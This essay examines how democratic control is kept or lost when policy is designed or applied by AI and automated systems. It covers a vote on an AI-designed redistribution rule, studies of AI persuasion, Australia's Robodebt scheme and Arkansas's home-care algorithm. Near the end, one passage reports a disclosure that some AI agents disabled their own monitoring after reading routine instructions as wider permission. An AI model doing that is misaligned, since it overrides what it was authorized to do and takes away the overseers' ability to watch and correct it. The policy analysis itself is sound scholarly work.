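The players voted only on which of two rules to use for four more rounds. Their votes set the odds instead of deciding the outcome, so if three of the four players chose the AI's rule, it had a 75% chance of being used. Within those limits they did authorize the rule, and they had good grounds for their choice because they had just played under it. But nobody had explained the rule to them, so a player who always contributed generously might never have discovered how harshly it treated people who contributed less.

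The researchers chose the AI's training objective, which was to win the most votes, and the players had no chance to reject it. Koster and colleagues argue that their method relieves AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of having to choose a goal for the AI, but this is only partly true because they chose this one. The researchers also picked the rival rules. The preprint describes this as one way for humans to keep control, but the players could not propose a third rule or object that one person got five times as many coins as everyone else.

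The vote also did not give the designer any authority, because people cannot give power to a recipient they do not know exists. Players knew the referees only as A and B, each with its own color and symbol, and nobody told them that an AI had designed one of the rules. The researchers accept that players who knew this might have preferred a human referee for that reason alone.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale for how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. At level 0 the authority decides alone. At level 1 it hears the public's view but still decides as it likes, and at level 3 the public's decision binds it. At level 5 the public also controls when and how such decisions happen. Inside the game, the vote came close to level 3, except for the lottery. For any real policy, the vote would reach level 1 at most, because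 it would only be evidence for someone else to consider.

The researchers deny that their results support "AI government" and call the method a way to develop policies that elected representatives could then adopt or reject. If Parliament adopted a tax rule designed this way, the rule's authority would come from Parliament's vote, and the laboratory result would be one argument for adopting it. Tax policy is a realistic example, since *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, reviews the use of machine learning to design auctions and tax policies.

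### People who lose every vote

The training program added up votes regardless of who cast them. A rule that won three votes in every group of four would have scored 75%, even if the head player lost every time.

Head players had some protection, because the others needed their coins. The researchers also trained the rule without human data, using simulated players who tried only to earn as much as possible. In unequal games, the resulting rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who had enough votes to keep it. But real head players soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and most players preferred the rule trained on human behavior. A minority that contributes little to the common fund would lack this protection. For example, a government could cut support for a small group of disabled claimants without losing any revenue.

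Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" but consider it less serious in their game because the poor outnumber the rich, as in real economies. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, much as constitutions limit what majorities may do. That could work, but someone would have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, because an AI can't settle those questions by winning more votes.

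The lottery at the end of the game did help minorities. A player outvoted three to one still had a one-in-four chance of getting the referee they wanted, whereas under majority rule they would have had no chance.

### Do people want a say, or a result?

The players had no chance to show whether they valued the vote itself. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026), a discussion paper from the Max Planck Society, describes an earlier tax experiment, unrelated to AI, that tested this more directly. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax to one of ten organizations. By default, a random draw picked the organization, but participants could give up some of their earnings to have a say in the choice.

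Many were willing to pay, and they paid more when their own vote counted for more. They also became more honest about their taxes. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for the sake of taking part. Most participants expected the others to pick organizations that they also found acceptable, and they were right.

That reading is reasonable, but people who expect to win a vote cannot tell us much about why people who expect to lose would still want one. A harder test would offer the vote to participants who know that most of the others disagree with them.

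If Engel is right, some people might happily give up their say to an AI that produced results they liked. They would still have a practical reason to keep their vote, since it lets them change course when the results get worse. People who value taking part would lose something even if the results were good, and they have a claim to an equal say even if others care less about having one.

Engel notes that early research found a strong aversion to algorithms, while newer studies find that this aversion depends on the context. Work by Henning and Langenbach suggests that people see public decisions by AI as fairer when they come with reasons. Because attitudes can vary in these ways, officials should be careful about treating one favorable poll as lasting consent.

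### Voting on an AI that can argue

Players judged the AI's rule by what it paid them, and the AI had no way to talk to them. If a system trained to win votes could also talk to voters, it could raise its score by persuading them instead of improving its rule, and nothing in the training objective would discourage this.

AI systems are now very good at changing minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.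 Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI systems' advantage. They answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while human debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and people could hardly tell when they were false.

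Voters who accept a good argument from a politician, newspaper or neighbor have still made their own decision, so persuasion does not by itself spoil a vote. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A rapid stream of claims that nobody has time to check is harder to classify, because voters could in principle inspect each claim but in practice accept many of them on trust.

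Laboratory results may also exaggerate the danger, because participants have agreed to sit through the conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies rely on this enforced exposure and do not ask whether people think it legitimate for an AI to approach them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used a normal chatbot, and some of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

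Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a political debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the persuasive abilities measured in studies have had a comparable effect in the real world.

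This is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into other conversations, but less so about open campaigning, because many people will choose to ask a chatbot how to vote. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a six-minute chat moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points out of 100. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Even a shift of one point could decide a close referendum if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way. The chatbot in the eight-week study argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects on the two sides would have partly canceled out.

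Rival campaigns can use the same tools, which should limit any one side's advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the models could sway a vote by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for. The conflict of interest would be greatest if voters were deciding whether to keep a company's AI in government and many of them got their information from that company's chatbot.

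The timing of a vote also matters, because the effects fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A referendum held the day after an intense AI campaign could therefore bind people for years to a view that many of them would soon abandon. A second vote some months later would correct much of this, provided the decision could still be reversed.

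## How control is lost between voters and officials: Robodebt

Voters can reverse a decision only if they learn about it, and officials make most decisions several steps away from any vote. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients under an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its method of calculating many of the debts had no basis in the law Parliament had passed.

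Political scientists study such failures with principal-agent theory, borrowed from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Agency loss is the difference between what the principal wanted and what the agent's action brings about. It arises when the agent has different aims and also knows things the principal does not. Both conditions matter because a principal could safely trust an agent with the same aims, and could give exact orders to an agent who knew nothing extra.

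### Four ways to keep control

Strøm (2000) describes parliamentary government as a single chain in which each agent answers to one principal. This makes it clearer who answers to whom, but if one agent hides something, voters may have no other way to find out. Americans, by contrast, elect a president and two houses of Congress separately, and these rivals have reasons to expose one another's failures.

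Strøm lists four controls, two of which come before the principal hands over any power. Contract design means settling the task and its limits in advance, which governments do mostly through the enabling law, the statute that gives an official or body a power. Screening means choosing agents who are competent and share the principal's aims, as parties try to do when they vet future ministers over many years. Once the agent is at work, the principal can demand reports and set up institutional checks, which let someone else, such as a court, block or overturn what the agent does. Strøm thinks parliamentary systems are better at screening than at controlling agents afterward.

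Reports on an agency can come from inspectors or from people with a grievance. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these methods police patrols and fire alarms. Patrols typically involve reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. This work is expensive, and most of it turns up nothing. With fire alarms, the legislature gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch an agency and complain, so a legislature that seldom inspects an agency may still have it under control.

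*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a disagreement among scholars. Some expect expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating a power amounts to giving it up, while others trust oversight to prevent this. When oversight relies on complaints, people can complain only if they can tell that something is wrong, and a complaint achieves little if it goes to the officials who caused the problem.

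### Small biases add up

A simple model shows when delegation is worth the risk. Suppose a legislature must decide how strictly a department should pursue benefit overpayments, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (every suspected dollar). The right level, *x*, depends on facts the legislature does not have, and it considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and *x*, so missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

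If the legislature decides without knowing *x*, its best choice is 0.5. The average of (0.5 − *x*)² over all values of *x* is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the legislature delegates the choice to a department that knows *x* but always aims too high by *b*. With full discretion, the department picks *x* + *b*, and the legislature loses *b*² every time. Delegating is better than deciding without knowing *x* as long as *b* is below about 0.29.

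The legislature can do better by setting a cap, *c*. When *x* is below *c* − *b*, the department picks the level it wants and the loss is *b*². When *x* is higher, the department picks *c* and the loss is (*c* − *x*)². The average loss is

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + *b*³/3 + (1 − *c*)³/3.

As *c* rises, this changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. This cap is the best for any *b* below one half, and it reduces the loss to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³.

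| Arrangement, with *b* = 0.2 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Legislature decides blind | 0.083 |
| Department has full discretion | 0.040 |
| Department has discretion up to a cap of 0.8 | 0.029 |

The cap works because it matters only when *x* is above 0.6. Values between 0.6 and 1 average 0.8, so in those cases the cap equals the legislature's best guess of *x*.

Parliamentary government is a chain of several agents. Suppose members of parliament want a level 0.1 higher than voters do, the cabinet wants 0.1 more than the members, the minister 0.1 more than the cabinet, and officials 0.1 more than the minister. The loss between each agent and the next is only 0.01. But the officials want a level 0.4 higher than voters do, so the voters' loss is 0.16, almost twice what it would be if they decided without information.

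This happens because all four agents lean the same way. If two leaned up and two leaned down by the same amount, the officials would end up where the voters wanted. If each agent were equally likely to lean either way, independently of the others, the average loss would be 0.04. A cap of 0.6 would reduce the loss from 0.16 to 0.075. The model assumes that agents obey the cap, but in Australia they did not.

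### How the debts arose

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints the overview of the commission's report.

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income. Employers reported each person's total earnings to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt's software compared this total with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in that period. It then treated the person as overpaid in every fortnight where this average was too high for the benefit they had received.

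In a hypothetical case, someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging would treat this person as having earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight. The government would then demand A$2,600 for the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the person owed nothing.

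The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had for years used mismatches with tax office data to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debts themselves.

Many people had little chance of providing the earnings details the department wanted. The letters asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, though the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Only about 40% of people had made contact during trials in 2015, so the department had good reason to expect to average most people's earnings by default. By late January 2017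 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. It also added a 10% penalty to debts without evidence that people had broken any reporting rule.

Robodebt used automated data matching, not machine learning. People wrote its rules, and the software did the arithmetic. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *ROBODEBT NEEDED MORE AI, NOT LESS* (2023), the center's director, Anton van den Hengel, blames "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". That description is fair, and Robodebt is a useful test of human delegation because the chain between voters and officials failed without any AI in it.

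### What the cabinet did not learn

Part of the pressure for the scheme came from voters, who in 2013 elected the Liberal-National Coalition, which had listed budget control and debt reduction as its second priority. In January 2015 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials in Human Services designed a scheme to fit these aims, and a senior manager pressed staff to deliver it on an unrealistic timetable. All of these agents leaned toward recovering more money with fewer staff, though nobody can quantify each one's bias.

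The Social Security Act 1991 should have limited what officials could do. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, officials in Human Services set out the main features of the scheme in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. That November, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act.

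The warning reached ministers once, in February 2015, when Morrison received a document in which officials noted that the law would have to change. He agreed that the two departments should work on this. By early March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. They also wrote that the scheme would not change how the government assessed income, a claim the Royal Commission found to be false. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on March 25, five weeks after Morrison signed the earlier document.

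Two inquiries disagreed about who was to blame. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why legislation was no longer needed. It also found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the scheme had changed enough to make legislation unnecessary.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared Morrison. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio in that year's budget. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and ministers relied on summaries from the finance department and hardly looked at the proposals. They treated the signatures of department heads as a guarantee that someone had resolved the legal questions. In the report's view, if Morrison had asked about these questions, officials would probably have answered that they now understood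 how the scheme complied with the law.

They also found that Mark Withnell, a manager in Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the revised scheme would not use averaging, though at least two of those officials knew by the time the committee met that it would. These officials had come to accept that automatic averaging was no different in principle from what compliance officers had long done. But the officers had used averaging only as a last resort, after looking for better information and finding none, and the software skipped this search.

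The later inquiry's account is less critical of the minister but more worrying for the theory of delegation. If Morrison simply failed to ask an obvious question, a more careful minister might have stopped the scheme. But if he behaved as any competent minister would have, ministers routinely approve proposals on guarantees they have no time to check, and replacing one minister with another would not help much.

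Parliament had not authorized averaging, though many voters might have supported it if asked. Authorizing it would have required changing the rules for benefits that people had received years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought such a bill would have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. Because officials left the legal problem out of the proposal, the government never had to argue for such a bill.

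### Alarms that changed nothing

People began complaining within weeks of the full launch. For three years the government found ways to keep going.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents welfare charities, writes to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics in the media |
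| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asks whether averaging is legal | Social Services officials give a misleading account |
| While the scheme runs | Members of an appeals tribunal rule that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Human Services corrects those cases and continues averaging |
| August 2018 | A private law firm advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Officials never have the draft finalized or act on it |
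| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that averaging cannot prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court | Human Services recalculates that debt as zero, which avoids a ruling |

The tribunal should have been an effective fire alarm, since its members were independent and understood the law. But they sent their rulings to the department that had made the mistake, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. The department could have appealed, which would have produced a more authoritative ruling. Instead, it settled each complaint separately, which hid the fault common to them all. Recipients who did not appeal, often because their debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated, gained nothing from other people's appeals.

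The Ombudsman's investigation was closer to police-patrol oversight, and it made matters worse. Social Services officials at first gave the Ombudsman only a new legal opinion, from 2017, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed them for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion and claimed that the scheme had since changed to meet its concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited this report against every critic, including a Senate committee.

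McCubbins and Schwartz could reasonably reply that their argument concerns the American Congress, whose members can gain by embarrassing a president's officials. In a parliamentary system, the governing party usually controls the lower house, and its members have less reason to respond to an alarm about their own ministers. Australian opposition politicians objected to Robodebt but did not have the votes to end it.

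Lawsuits ended the practice after complaints had failed to. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. Two months later, the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaging alone. Shortly afterward, the government settled a case brought by a recipient named Amato, and the Federal Court declared as part of the settlement that averaging was not a sufficient basis for a debt.

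### The cost

The government expected the reviews to save A$1.1 billion. Instead it repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts worth A$1.751 billion. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the scheme ended up costing the government A$565 million.

Robodebt caused more than financial harm. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence given to the inquiry by mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

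The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. In September 2025, after an appeal against that settlement, the government offered victims a further A$475 million, iTnews reported.

### When the agent is an AI

Robodebt's software had no discretion, so it was only a tool used by human agents. An AI system that weighed the evidence and decided whether someone owed money would be more like an agent itself, because its decisions could depart from what anyone had ordered. In the model, *b* would be a consistent lean in the system's outputs, whether or not the system had preferences.

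Human caseworkers err in different directions. If half of them aim 0.2 too high and half 0.2 too low, each decision is still wrong by 0.2, but the errors cancel out in the department's total. A claimant who asks for a second opinion may also get a caseworker who errs in the other direction. If one AI system decides every case 0.2 too high, the errors add up, and a review by the same system will repeat them.

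One advantage of a shared error is that a government can correct it everywhere at once. Australia could promise in 2020 to refund every debt that relied on averaging because a single method had produced them all. Mistakes that thousands of caseworkers had each made in their own way would be much harder to find and reverse.

The legislature may also not know the size of the lean. Legislators who have dealt with a department for decades have some idea of how its officials think, but they may badly misjudge a new AI system. Suppose *b* is 0.2, but the legislature fears that it is 0.4 and sets a cap of 0.6. The average loss is 0.040, so the cap is no better than full discretion. Uncertainty about the direction is easier to handle. If the legislature knows that the system is off by 0.2 but not which way, it can set a floor of 0.2 and a cap of 0.8. The loss is 0.029 in either case, because the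 floor never affects a system that aims high and the cap never affects one that aims low.

No single number can describe an AI system's errors, because the system could be accurate for people with steady wages and badly wrong for casual workers, as Robodebt's income averaging was. A department can at least test the system on thousands of past cases before using it, which it can't do with a new minister. But testing helps only if staff know the right answers in those cases, wait for the results before using the system, and check them separately for each group. Robodebt's managers launched the online system without properly evaluating their trials.

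Agents can also do things that nobody asked them to do. In October 2026 ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI's disclosure that some of its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given. An official may make the same mistake, but one who is unsure can remember how colleagues got into trouble and ask a manager first. (Even an agent that stays within its instructions can do harm if they state the aims incompletely.)

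Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes conditions for delegating to such systems. Users should decide which activities they hand over, so that a system does not acquire power through default settings or vague, general consent. They should set clear limits, such as a maximum payment or a point at which the system must ask them again, and should be able to see what it did and under whose authority. They must also be able to interrupt it and take back the power they gave it.

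Mateescu's conditions are meant for individuals and their AI assistants, but they also suit a government department. One condition is that people keep enough practical skill to supervise the work. When Robodebt's online system failed, Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer inquiries. If a department had no one left who knew how to assess a claim, it would still have the right to switch off its AI, but doing so would stop payments.

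### Someone to punish

Ministers who betray the trust of the people they answer to can lose office, and officials can lose promotions, jobs or their freedom. The prospect of this keeps some of them honest. The owners of an AI system can retrain it or shut it down, which may prevent the next mistake, but threatening to do so does not deter the system the way the threat of losing a career can deter an official. Any deterrent therefore has to work on people and companies.

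Robodebt shows that this can be hard even when all the agents are human. Besides Withnell, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found only Serena Wilson, a senior official in Social Services, guilty of serious corrupt conduct. She had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The findings came eleven years after the cabinet committee approved the scheme, and both officials had retired by then. The investigators referred neither of them for prosecution, because prosecutors could not use key admissions from the investigation in a criminal trial. ACOSS (2026) said the outcome would be devastating for the victims.

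Institutions that oversee officials also need oversight. The Commission at first decided not to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that the Commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the people under suspicion.

The minister is the obvious person to hold responsible for an AI system's decisions. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, an elected politician must answer to parliament for each government decision, whether or not they were personally at fault. This suits AI because nobody has to prove that the minister understood the system. But the penalty is political, so it works only if members of parliament or voters care enough to impose it. Australia set up its Royal Commission only after voters changed the government in May 2022, more than two years after the averaging stopped.

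An official who approves a system is easier to punish, as long as there is a record of who approved what. The National Anti-Corruption Commission suggests that any budget measure like Robodebt should come with a written opinion from an independent legal adviser stating that it complies with the law. A department could similarly have a named official certify which uses an AI system has passed tests for, and suspend the system if its errors exceed a stated level. It would be fair to punish this official for skipping the tests or hiding the results, but not for a fault that no reasonable test would have found.

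Harsh penalties can backfire because they give people a reason to conceal mistakes. Much of the damage from Robodebt came after officials had strong reasons to doubt that it was lawful. Penalties should therefore be much lighter for officials who report an error early than for those who cover it up. Officials should also remain accountable after they retire, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended allowing disciplinary findings against former officials and heads of agencies.

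The company that supplies an AI often knows more about the AI's weaknesses than the department does. A contract can make the company pay for errors or bar it from future work, which may lead it to test more carefully. These penalties are a weak threat if the department has no other supplier. They also cover only faults in the product, and a department that misuses a sound product should not be able to blame the supplier.

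Most of the people who contributed to Robodebt were not dishonest, or at least nobody could prove they were. Justice Murphy, the judge in the class action, thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. With an AI whose workings nobody can read, officials could claim ignorance more often and more truthfully, so penalties for lying would apply to only a small share of failures.

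Officials would have less excuse for not knowing how an automated system makes decisions if they had a duty to find out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them. Experts who had read Robodebt's rules could have spotted the averaging and compared it with the Act. The Commission also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit these systems, which would add regular checks to oversight that had relied too much on complaints. If a system learns from data, the auditors would need access to the version the department was using, and they would have to run their own test cases on it, including cases of people with irregular work.

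## Citizens set aims, AI chooses means: home care in Arkansas

Robodebt's averaging conflicted with a precise rule that Parliament had written. Many laws are vaguer. A legislature may tell a department to give disabled people help at home according to need and within a budget, without saying how to measure need or who should get less help when the money runs out. If software fills in these details, citizens might still be in control, provided they chose the purpose and the software only determined how to achieve it.

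Christiano proposed a division of labor like this for human government in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose society's aims, including how much of one aim to give up for another, while politicians, officials and experts find the means. Citizens might decide that helping disabled people stay in their own homes is worth higher taxes. Experts would work out whether one long visit a day prevents more falls than three short ones. According to *Values Only Voting* (2017), a critical post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Christiano thinks typical citizens can judge aims but would have to become experts in sociology, economics and political science to judge means.

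On this view, everyone keeps an equal say over aims, and an AI system that found better means would not reduce that say. But citizens need some assurance that the experts, or the AI, are working toward the aims they chose.

### Trusting experts you cannot check

Christiano looks for this assurance in how experts, politicians and citizens are connected. In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), experts rule out policies that depend on theories no competent expert finds credible, and politicians and citizens choose among the rest.

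The filter works only if experts compete and criticize one another openly. They should also differ in their politics, or a shared bias could pass for knowledge. People with overlapping knowledge must connect the experts to the public. A minister's adviser may be unable to do original research in health economics but can follow an argument between two health economists. A journalist can follow the adviser, and a reader can follow the journalist. Finally, rival parties and interest groups need enough expertise of their own to notice when officials are pursuing some other aim.

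Most people have little time for any of this. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) therefore connects the quality of democracy to economic institutions, such as unions, that keep their members informed. People who are too ill to work are unlikely to have a union, so they may depend on a charity or a legal aid office.

### How Arkansas set the hours

Medicaid is the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes. States run it with federal money, and in Arkansas it pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as getting out of bed, washing and eating. For about 17 years, nurses used their own judgment to set each person's hours of care, often up to 56 a week, according to the legal database Midpage (2017).

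In January 2016 Arkansas merged two home-care programs into one, ARChoices, and began setting recipients' hours of care with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

A nurse still visited each person and entered answers to a long list of questions. The software scored about 60 of the answers and used a kind of flowchart to place the person in a category. Each category had a fixed number of hours of care, which the nurse could not change. People had written all the rules, which filled about 20 pages, so the software used no machine learning.

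The categories came from interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers. Their studies could support estimates of how much care people in one category need compared with people in another, but not how many hours of care each category should get, so the state decided that. If one category needs twice as much care as another, the department could give them 40 and 20 hours or 56 and 28.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 the software allowed her 32, although her condition had not improved. Bradley Ledgerwood, a city council member with cerebral palsy, also lost many hours. His mother had given up a job to become his paid caregiver. Seven recipients, including Ledgerwood, sued in state court, alleging an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. According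 to Midpage's summary of the case, people went without food, stayed in soiled clothing and missed treatments.

Officials said the nurses' discretion had invited favoritism and that many people's hours had gone up. Recipients replied that the state had produced no evidence of favoritism and no figures on how hours had changed. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* states that hours fell for nearly half the people in the program.

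Some of the cuts were mistakes. In an earlier federal lawsuit, Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, asked one of the method's designers, Brant Fries, to work through the assessment of a recipient named Ethel Jacobs. The exercise exposed a miscalculation, and the state agreed to restore Jacobs's hours. The software supplier had also installed a version that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, but he did not consider it an error because New York used the same version. The supplier admitted to miscoding cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

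Christiano's conditions failed here in the middle of the chain. Fries understood the method, but the nurses could only tell people that the computer had decided. The department found the mistakes only once it was in court. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that De Liban also discovered the department had not projected how large the cuts would be. By De Liban's count, only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won. As with Robodebt, a successful appeal changed that person's result but not the method.

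The old system had faults too, since two nurses might have given Dobbs different hours. A written method can at least treat like cases alike, and outsiders can examine it. Fries had advised the state to phase in cuts and let staff adjust the results, and he thought officials were foolish to ignore this advice.

### Two people and sixty hours

Suppose the software had contained no mistakes and the legislature had required it to allocate care by need within the budget. Two recipients, Ana and Ben, each need 40 hours of care a week, but only 60 hours are available. Each weekly hour of care they lack raises the chance of a hospital stay that year by 2 percentage points for Ana and 1 point for Ben. Everyone accepts these figures.

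| Meaning of "by need" | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Ana's added risk | Ben's added risk | Extra hospital stays per 100 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the same share of each person's need | 30 | 30 | 20% | 10% | 30 |
| Give both the same added risk | 33⅓ | 26⅔ | 13.3% | 13.3% | 27 |
| Prevent as many hospital stays as possible | 40 | 20 | 0% | 20% | 20 |

All three splits follow the instruction, and better forecasts would not show which is right, so the software chooses an aim when it picks one. Ben could reasonably object to losing half the care he needs so that Ana loses none. Ana could object that an equal split ignores the greater danger.

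A programmer could make this choice with a single number. Let *a* and *b* be the hours that Ana and Ben go without, so *a* + *b* = 20, and tell the software to minimize

*w* × *a*² + *b*².

The value is smallest when *a* = 20/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 1, both get 30 hours. If *w* is 2, the result is the split with equal added risk. If *w* is 3, Ana gets 35 hours and Ben gets 25. In the program, *w* would look like any other technical setting.

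The instruction favors Ana if need is defined by risk, because her risk is greater. That definition is sensible, but whoever writes it then makes the choice.

Every administrator makes small choices of this kind, and a legislature that tried to make them all would have no time for other work. The size of a choice's effect is a better guide to who should make it than whether it involves values. Staff can decide what time an aide visits, but ten hours of care a week can determine whether someone is able to live at home.

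### The missing public notice

Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act gives the public a chance to object to choices like these. It requires an agency to publish a notice and consider people's comments before adopting a rule. In late 2015 the department published a notice about renewing and merging the care programs, but the recipients argued that the notice did not disclose the new way of setting hours.

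Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and cutting their hours under the new method. The department appealed, arguing that it had substantially complied with the law and that recipients knew about the change. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld Griffen's order. It found that the plaintiffs were likely to win on the question of notice and that money could not make up for the harm they faced in the meantime.

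On May 14, 2018, Griffen ruled that the notice had failed to describe the nature and significance of the change, and barred the state from using the method for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. The department responded with an emergency rule. Griffen blocked that too, because recipients would probably have lost hours of care before they could comment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

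After a state judge blocked the algorithm, the department could not simply go back to relying on nurses' judgment. A federal Medicaid official told the state in an email, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, that it could not use nurse discretion to set hours. The department therefore had to satisfy both the judge and the federal agency.

Griffen also held the department in contempt of court. The state Supreme Court overturned this order, but a dissenting justice wrote that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the May ruling by taking its emergency rule to the legislature (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*).

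The department then adopted a new rule, which took effect on October 1, 2018. Griffen found that the department had followed the proper procedure this time and lifted the ban. Womack (2019), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, dismissed the department's remaining appeal because there was no longer a ban to challenge. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on Griffen's holding that an agency exceeds its powers when it adopts a rule with defective notice.

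The courts enforced a procedure for making rules, which a harsh rule can still satisfy. They did not hold that Arkansas had to keep human assessors or that the algorithm's priorities were wrong. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, TechTonic Justice, an organization that De Liban founded, describes the next system, which was simpler but classified 30% of the people in the program as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal.

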